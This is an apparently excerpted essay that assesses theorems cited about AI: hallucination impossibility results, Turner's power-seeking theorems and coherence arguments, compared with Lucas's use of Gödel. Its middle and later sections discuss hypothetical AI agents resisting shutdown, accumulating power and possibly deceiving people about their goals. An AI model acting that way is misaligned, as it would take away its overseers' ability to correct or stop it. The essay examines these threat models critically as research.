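In the usual sense, a language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define the word more broadly so that they can prove a theorem about it. They assume a function f that gives the only correct output for each input. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if, however much training it gets, its output differs from f's for at least one input.

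Their proof starts with any set of models that a program can list. We number the models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number the possible inputs s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We define f so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s output for s₀, f(s₁) differs from h₁'s output for s₁, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one answer wrong. A similar construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

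The function f is computable, but it need not reflect the truth about the world. If a model answers "Paris" when we ask for the capital of France, we can choose an f for which "Paris" is wrong. The theorem shows that no model on the list matches every computable f. But for any particular computable f, the program that computes f gets everything right. The same construction would make any person hallucinate, because we can always define an f that differs from the person's answers.

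Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world, since their formal world is part of it. This doesn't follow if the real world supplies one particular f. Their result is more informative about models with limited computing time. Some well-defined tasks take longer than such a model has, so it can't answer every instance correctly. It could still say that it doesn't know, but Xu and colleagues count this as a hallucination unless f gives the same reply.

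*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem. It allows a question to have several acceptable answers and proves that, for some choice of acceptable answers, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. But those questions can still be very rare. If a model were wrong only about questions longer than a million words, it would be wrong about infinitely many questions, but users would almost never see an error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional". The theorem doesn't support this, because it doesn't cover how often people ask the questions that a model gets wrong.

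In September 2025, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejected the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It also accepted that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer. Both statements can be true. A program that stores a few verified facts and answers "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates in the usual sense, but it leaves most questions unanswered. Turing described this trade-off in 1948.

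OpenAI and Xu et al. can both be right, because they mean different things by "hallucination". But OpenAI's reply shows only that hallucination is avoidable in principle. A useful model also has to detect when its answer is likely to be wrong, and it won't abstain if it assigns a high probability to a false answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, attributes hallucinations to training and tests that reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess can only help. In a talk of the same title about this work, Vempala (2025) proposed giving wrong answers a negative score. For example, suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −3. A model that is right with probability p averages p − 3(1 − p) by answering, so it should answer only if p is above 75%.

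Some summaries reported the opposite of OpenAI's conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* attributed to the company the view that language models will always hallucinate. Illinois Tech's library page *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites the paper by Kalai and colleagues and says that hallucinations are now known to be inevitable. The confusion may have come from Vempala's narrower claim that models that have only gone through the first stage of training must hallucinate when they can't tell valid statements from invalid ones. Later training could in principle teach them to abstain.

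Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, uses "hallucination" in yet another sense. For him, a model hallucinates when its answer is more confident than the information in its components justifies, even if the answer is true. He proves that, under certain conditions, no way of combining this information can be truthful, add no unjustified confidence, use every relevant component and give the best possible answer all at once. One condition is that the components compete over a fact they all hold. Despite the paper's title, he says this doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail.

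Karpowicz's theorems come from the mathematics of auctions and probability, and they don't use incompleteness. He compares them with Gödel's theorem, but he describes the comparison as speculation and says that it is neither a premise nor a consequence of his results. He contrasts his work with a 2024 paper by Banerjee and colleagues, who used Gödel's theorem as a premise. As he summarises it, they argued that a language model can't verify its own responses because its training data are incomplete. But training data are incomplete only in the ordinary sense that they leave out some facts, as an encyclopaedia does, which is not what "incomplete" means in Gödel's theorem.

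## How similar are theorems cited in arguments about AI risk?

Papers that apply incompleteness to AI mostly predict what AI systems will be unable to do. Some arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous rely on two other mathematical results, one about agents that keep their options open and one about preferences. Neither result is related to Gödel's theorem, but critics make the same objection to these arguments that logicians make to Lucas's, that the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem without a further premise.

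### The power-seeking theorem

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and gaining power is a standard example of such a goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proved a version of the idea for simple mathematical environments.

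The environments are finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward in the long run. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. At γ = 1, only the long-run average matters.

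Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state s by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. One action seeks more power than another, in this technical sense, if it leads on average to states with more POWER.

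The theorem rests on counting. Suppose Pac-Man can end up in three ways: a ghost eats him, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to the three outcomes. Being eaten gets the highest reward in two of the six, so staying alive is optimal in the other four.

Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward, and one set of long-run outcomes contains an exact copy of another, separate set. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out. If it is one of 1,000 final states an agent can choose among, each with a different reward, shutdown is the best choice in only one permutation in 1,000.

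Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3, so the result isn't true by definition. The theorem also applies beyond shutdown. For example, it implies that a robot will tend not to end up idling in any given spot in a room.

Randomness can make the condition about exact copies hard to meet. If Pac-Man's ghosts move at random, he can still guarantee a particular final screen by dying at once, but no policy that keeps him alive can guarantee one. The outcomes of staying alive therefore contain no exact copy of the outcome of dying.

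### From reward functions to AI systems

The paper's abstract claims only that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power in certain environments. The closing discussion goes further. It considers a hypothetical intelligent agent in the real world and says that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". It also conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Later, it warns that the results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In an online exchange, one critic thought the title could still give the impression of a proof. Turner replied that he had already hedged his claims more carefully than most researchers.

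To get from the theorem to a prediction about AI systems, we need at least three further premises:

- A trained system pursues a goal that works like a reward function, and pursues it well enough for results about optimal policies to be a guide.
- Goals that favour power are likely to arise, as well as being numerous.
- The system would seek power to a degree that is catastrophic for people.

Turner and colleagues point out, in their footnotes and discussion, a problem with treating their result as a statement about likelihood. The claim that "most" permutations favour power counts every permutation equally, but developers don't pick reward functions at random. Developers usually try to specify good ones, though Turner and colleagues add that it may be hard to find any that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

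Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses on how far agents would go in seeking power. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim, the one the argument for existential risk needs.

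*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), a follow-up paper, replaced optimality with *retargetability* to make the first premise less demanding. A decision-making procedure with adjustable settings is retargetable from outcome A to a set of outcomes B if some fixed rearrangement of its settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such rearrangements and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

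The more general theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal, and it covers many procedures that don't optimise anything. For example, a procedure with six settings might send Pac-Man to the ghost on setting 1 and to the fruit on the other five. A procedure that ignores its settings and picks one of the three outcomes at random also counts, because it keeps Pac-Man alive with probability 2/3. "Tend to seek power" can therefore describe an agent that isn't trying to do anything. Anyone who argues that AI systems will work to gain power still has to show that those systems will have goals.

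### Turner's later view

Turner came to think he had misunderstood reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he argues that reward in modern training mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A network trained this way need not be trying to get reward, just as a student whose work was marked need not care about marks. We may therefore learn little about what training produces from a theorem about the best policy for each reward function. He wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on power-seeking theorems.

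To show why counting can mislead, Turner quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using only some of the possible problems. Such networks also solve new problems, even though almost all functions that fit the training problems perfectly give wrong answers to the others. Counting functions would lead us to expect failure, but training is far more likely to produce some functions than others. Belrose and Pope were criticising a different argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that deceive people about their goals. But their example also shows why the number of reward functions that favour power doesn't give us the probability that a trained system will favour it.

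Turner still worried about governments misusing AI and about people turning AI models into agents for large projects, and he didn't conclude that AI is safe. His memo also excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. When a commenter described long training of this kind on many different tasks, Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea, though it wasn't obvious to him that it would lead to disaster by default.

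### Coherence theorems

The other argument starts from a theorem about choice under uncertainty by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The theorem has four axioms:

1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
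3. **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.
4. **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. For instance, if three outcomes have utilities 10, 6 and 0, the agent prefers getting the middle one for certain to an even chance of the other two, which has an average utility of 5.

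Writers on AI risk have often summarised this and related results as showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue *dominated* strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way that the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers add that a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such strategies, and so would maximise expected utility. They usually suggest that it would then seek resources and resist shutdown.

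In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with certain beliefs will accept bets they are sure to lose, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

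Thornley thinks completeness is the doubtful assumption. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what he calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

The usual objection to such gaps is that they let other people exploit her. Say she has the egg and a dollar. She might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar worse off. But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. She can follow the rule of never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley shows that if she knows in advance what trades are coming, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences, this rule protects her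 from all such losses and never makes her act against her preferences. So an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility.

The mistake may also have affected safety research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to design an AI that would let people shut it down. Thornley has argued that it failed because it considered only agents with complete preferences, and he thinks it did so because of coherence arguments.

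### Replies to Thornley

One commenter answered with a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any situation to any other, and nobody can lead it through a series of switches that ends where it began and leaves it with less money. Then if it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it would have to be paid to go from C back to A. This does derive a fact about preferences from the assumption that the agent can't be exploited, but giving the agent a price for every switch assumes something like completeness, as the commenter acknowledged. Thornley replied that the theorem rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility.

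They eventually agreed about the mathematics, but not about whether anyone had made a mistake. The commenter thought readers shouldn't expect a plain English summary to list every assumption of a theorem, because it can't. Another commenter said that by Thornley's standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, because Kenneth Arrow's theorem also has assumptions that might not hold.

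A summary of a theorem should mention an assumption if the conclusion depends on it and the audience might doubt it. Some of the summaries are also hard to read as merely omitting assumptions for brevity. According to Thornley, the claim seems to go back to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who said he had derived the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley found that Omohundro had overlooked completeness in this derivation. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more precisely and proves it false.

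Some defences don't need the strong claim. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence considerations push AI systems towards pursuing goals. This could be true even if some systems with incomplete preferences avoid every loss, but it would then be a claim about how AI systems develop, which no theorem settles.

Even if an AI maximises expected utility, it need not seek power. If outcomes can include everything that happens, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. We need to know something about what an AI values to predict that it will resist shutdown.

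### The three cases side by side

| | Lucas's argument | Power-seeking theorem | Coherence theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal object | A consistent formal system | An optimal policy in a finite decision process | Preferences that satisfy four axioms |
| Real counterpart | A mathematician | A trained AI system | An advanced AI system |
| Main missing premise | People can tell which systems are consistent | Training tends to produce goals that favour power | Advanced AI has complete preferences |
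| Who made the strong claim | Lucas and Penrose, but not Gödel | Partly the researchers who proved it, who also added a warning | Later writers on AI |
| Could someone supply the premise? | Only by showing that people can do something no program can | Perhaps, by studying how training shapes goals | Perhaps, for particular systems |
| Support apart from the theorem | Intuitions about human insight | Informal arguments about useful goals | Arguments that developers will build systems with goals |

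Gödel stopped at his disjunction, but Lucas and Penrose claimed outright that the mind is not a machine. The strong conclusion from coherence theorems also came from people other than those who proved them. The paper by Turner and colleagues differs because it contains both a strong claim about shutdown and a warning against reading its results as a proof.

Raatikainen notes that Lucas said people can surpass any consistent system that includes arithmetic, but when pressed often defended only the weaker claim that nobody can name a particular system and show that it matches the mind. In the discussion of Thornley's post, the defence of coherence theorems was likewise reduced to a weaker claim, about agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

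Lucas and Penrose used a theorem to argue that machines can't have minds like ours, while the other two arguments are about the harm capable machines might do. So people who doubt AI and people who fear it can both claim more than a theorem proves.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Swedish logician Torkel Franzén wrote a book about misuses of incompleteness, *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005), which Raatikainen recommends as an accessible survey. Some of Franzén's examples are loose analogies, such as the claim that the Bible or a constitution must be incomplete, although neither is a formal system containing arithmetic. The arguments about AI risk are better than these analogies because decision processes and preferences are reasonable models of agents. Thornley and Turner do not rely on Franzén or Lucas in their criticisms, and the precedent raised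 in the discussion of Thornley's post was Arrow's theorem.

A more important difference is that Lucas claimed to have refuted mechanism, and a refutation fails if one of its premises is unsupported. A warning about AI risk can be reasonable without proof, because a danger only has to be likely enough to justify precautions. A simplified model can help show that it is that likely. The power-seeking theorem is also a reply to the objection that people expect AI to seek power only because they imagine it with human drives. In the environments the theorem covers, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, without any assumption of human drives.

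The missing premises about AI are also easier to investigate than Lucas's premise about idealised minds, which no experiment on actual people can test. Researchers can train AI systems and observe whether they resist shutdown or have gaps in their preferences. The results can provide some evidence about the behaviour of much more capable systems, but they won't settle the question.

The concern about power-seeking is older than the theorem and doesn't depend on it. Thorstad doubts the informal arguments too. He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to consider giving people tumours for research. This suggests such models don't take instructions as literally as some thought experiments assume, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do.

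Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the case for power-seeking in a different way. He points out that the existing theorems make quite specific assumptions about goals, in particular that an agent maximises rewards that add up over time. He thinks instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what AI agents do if they have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. But he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophic risk, because it is still unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to train out of AI systems.
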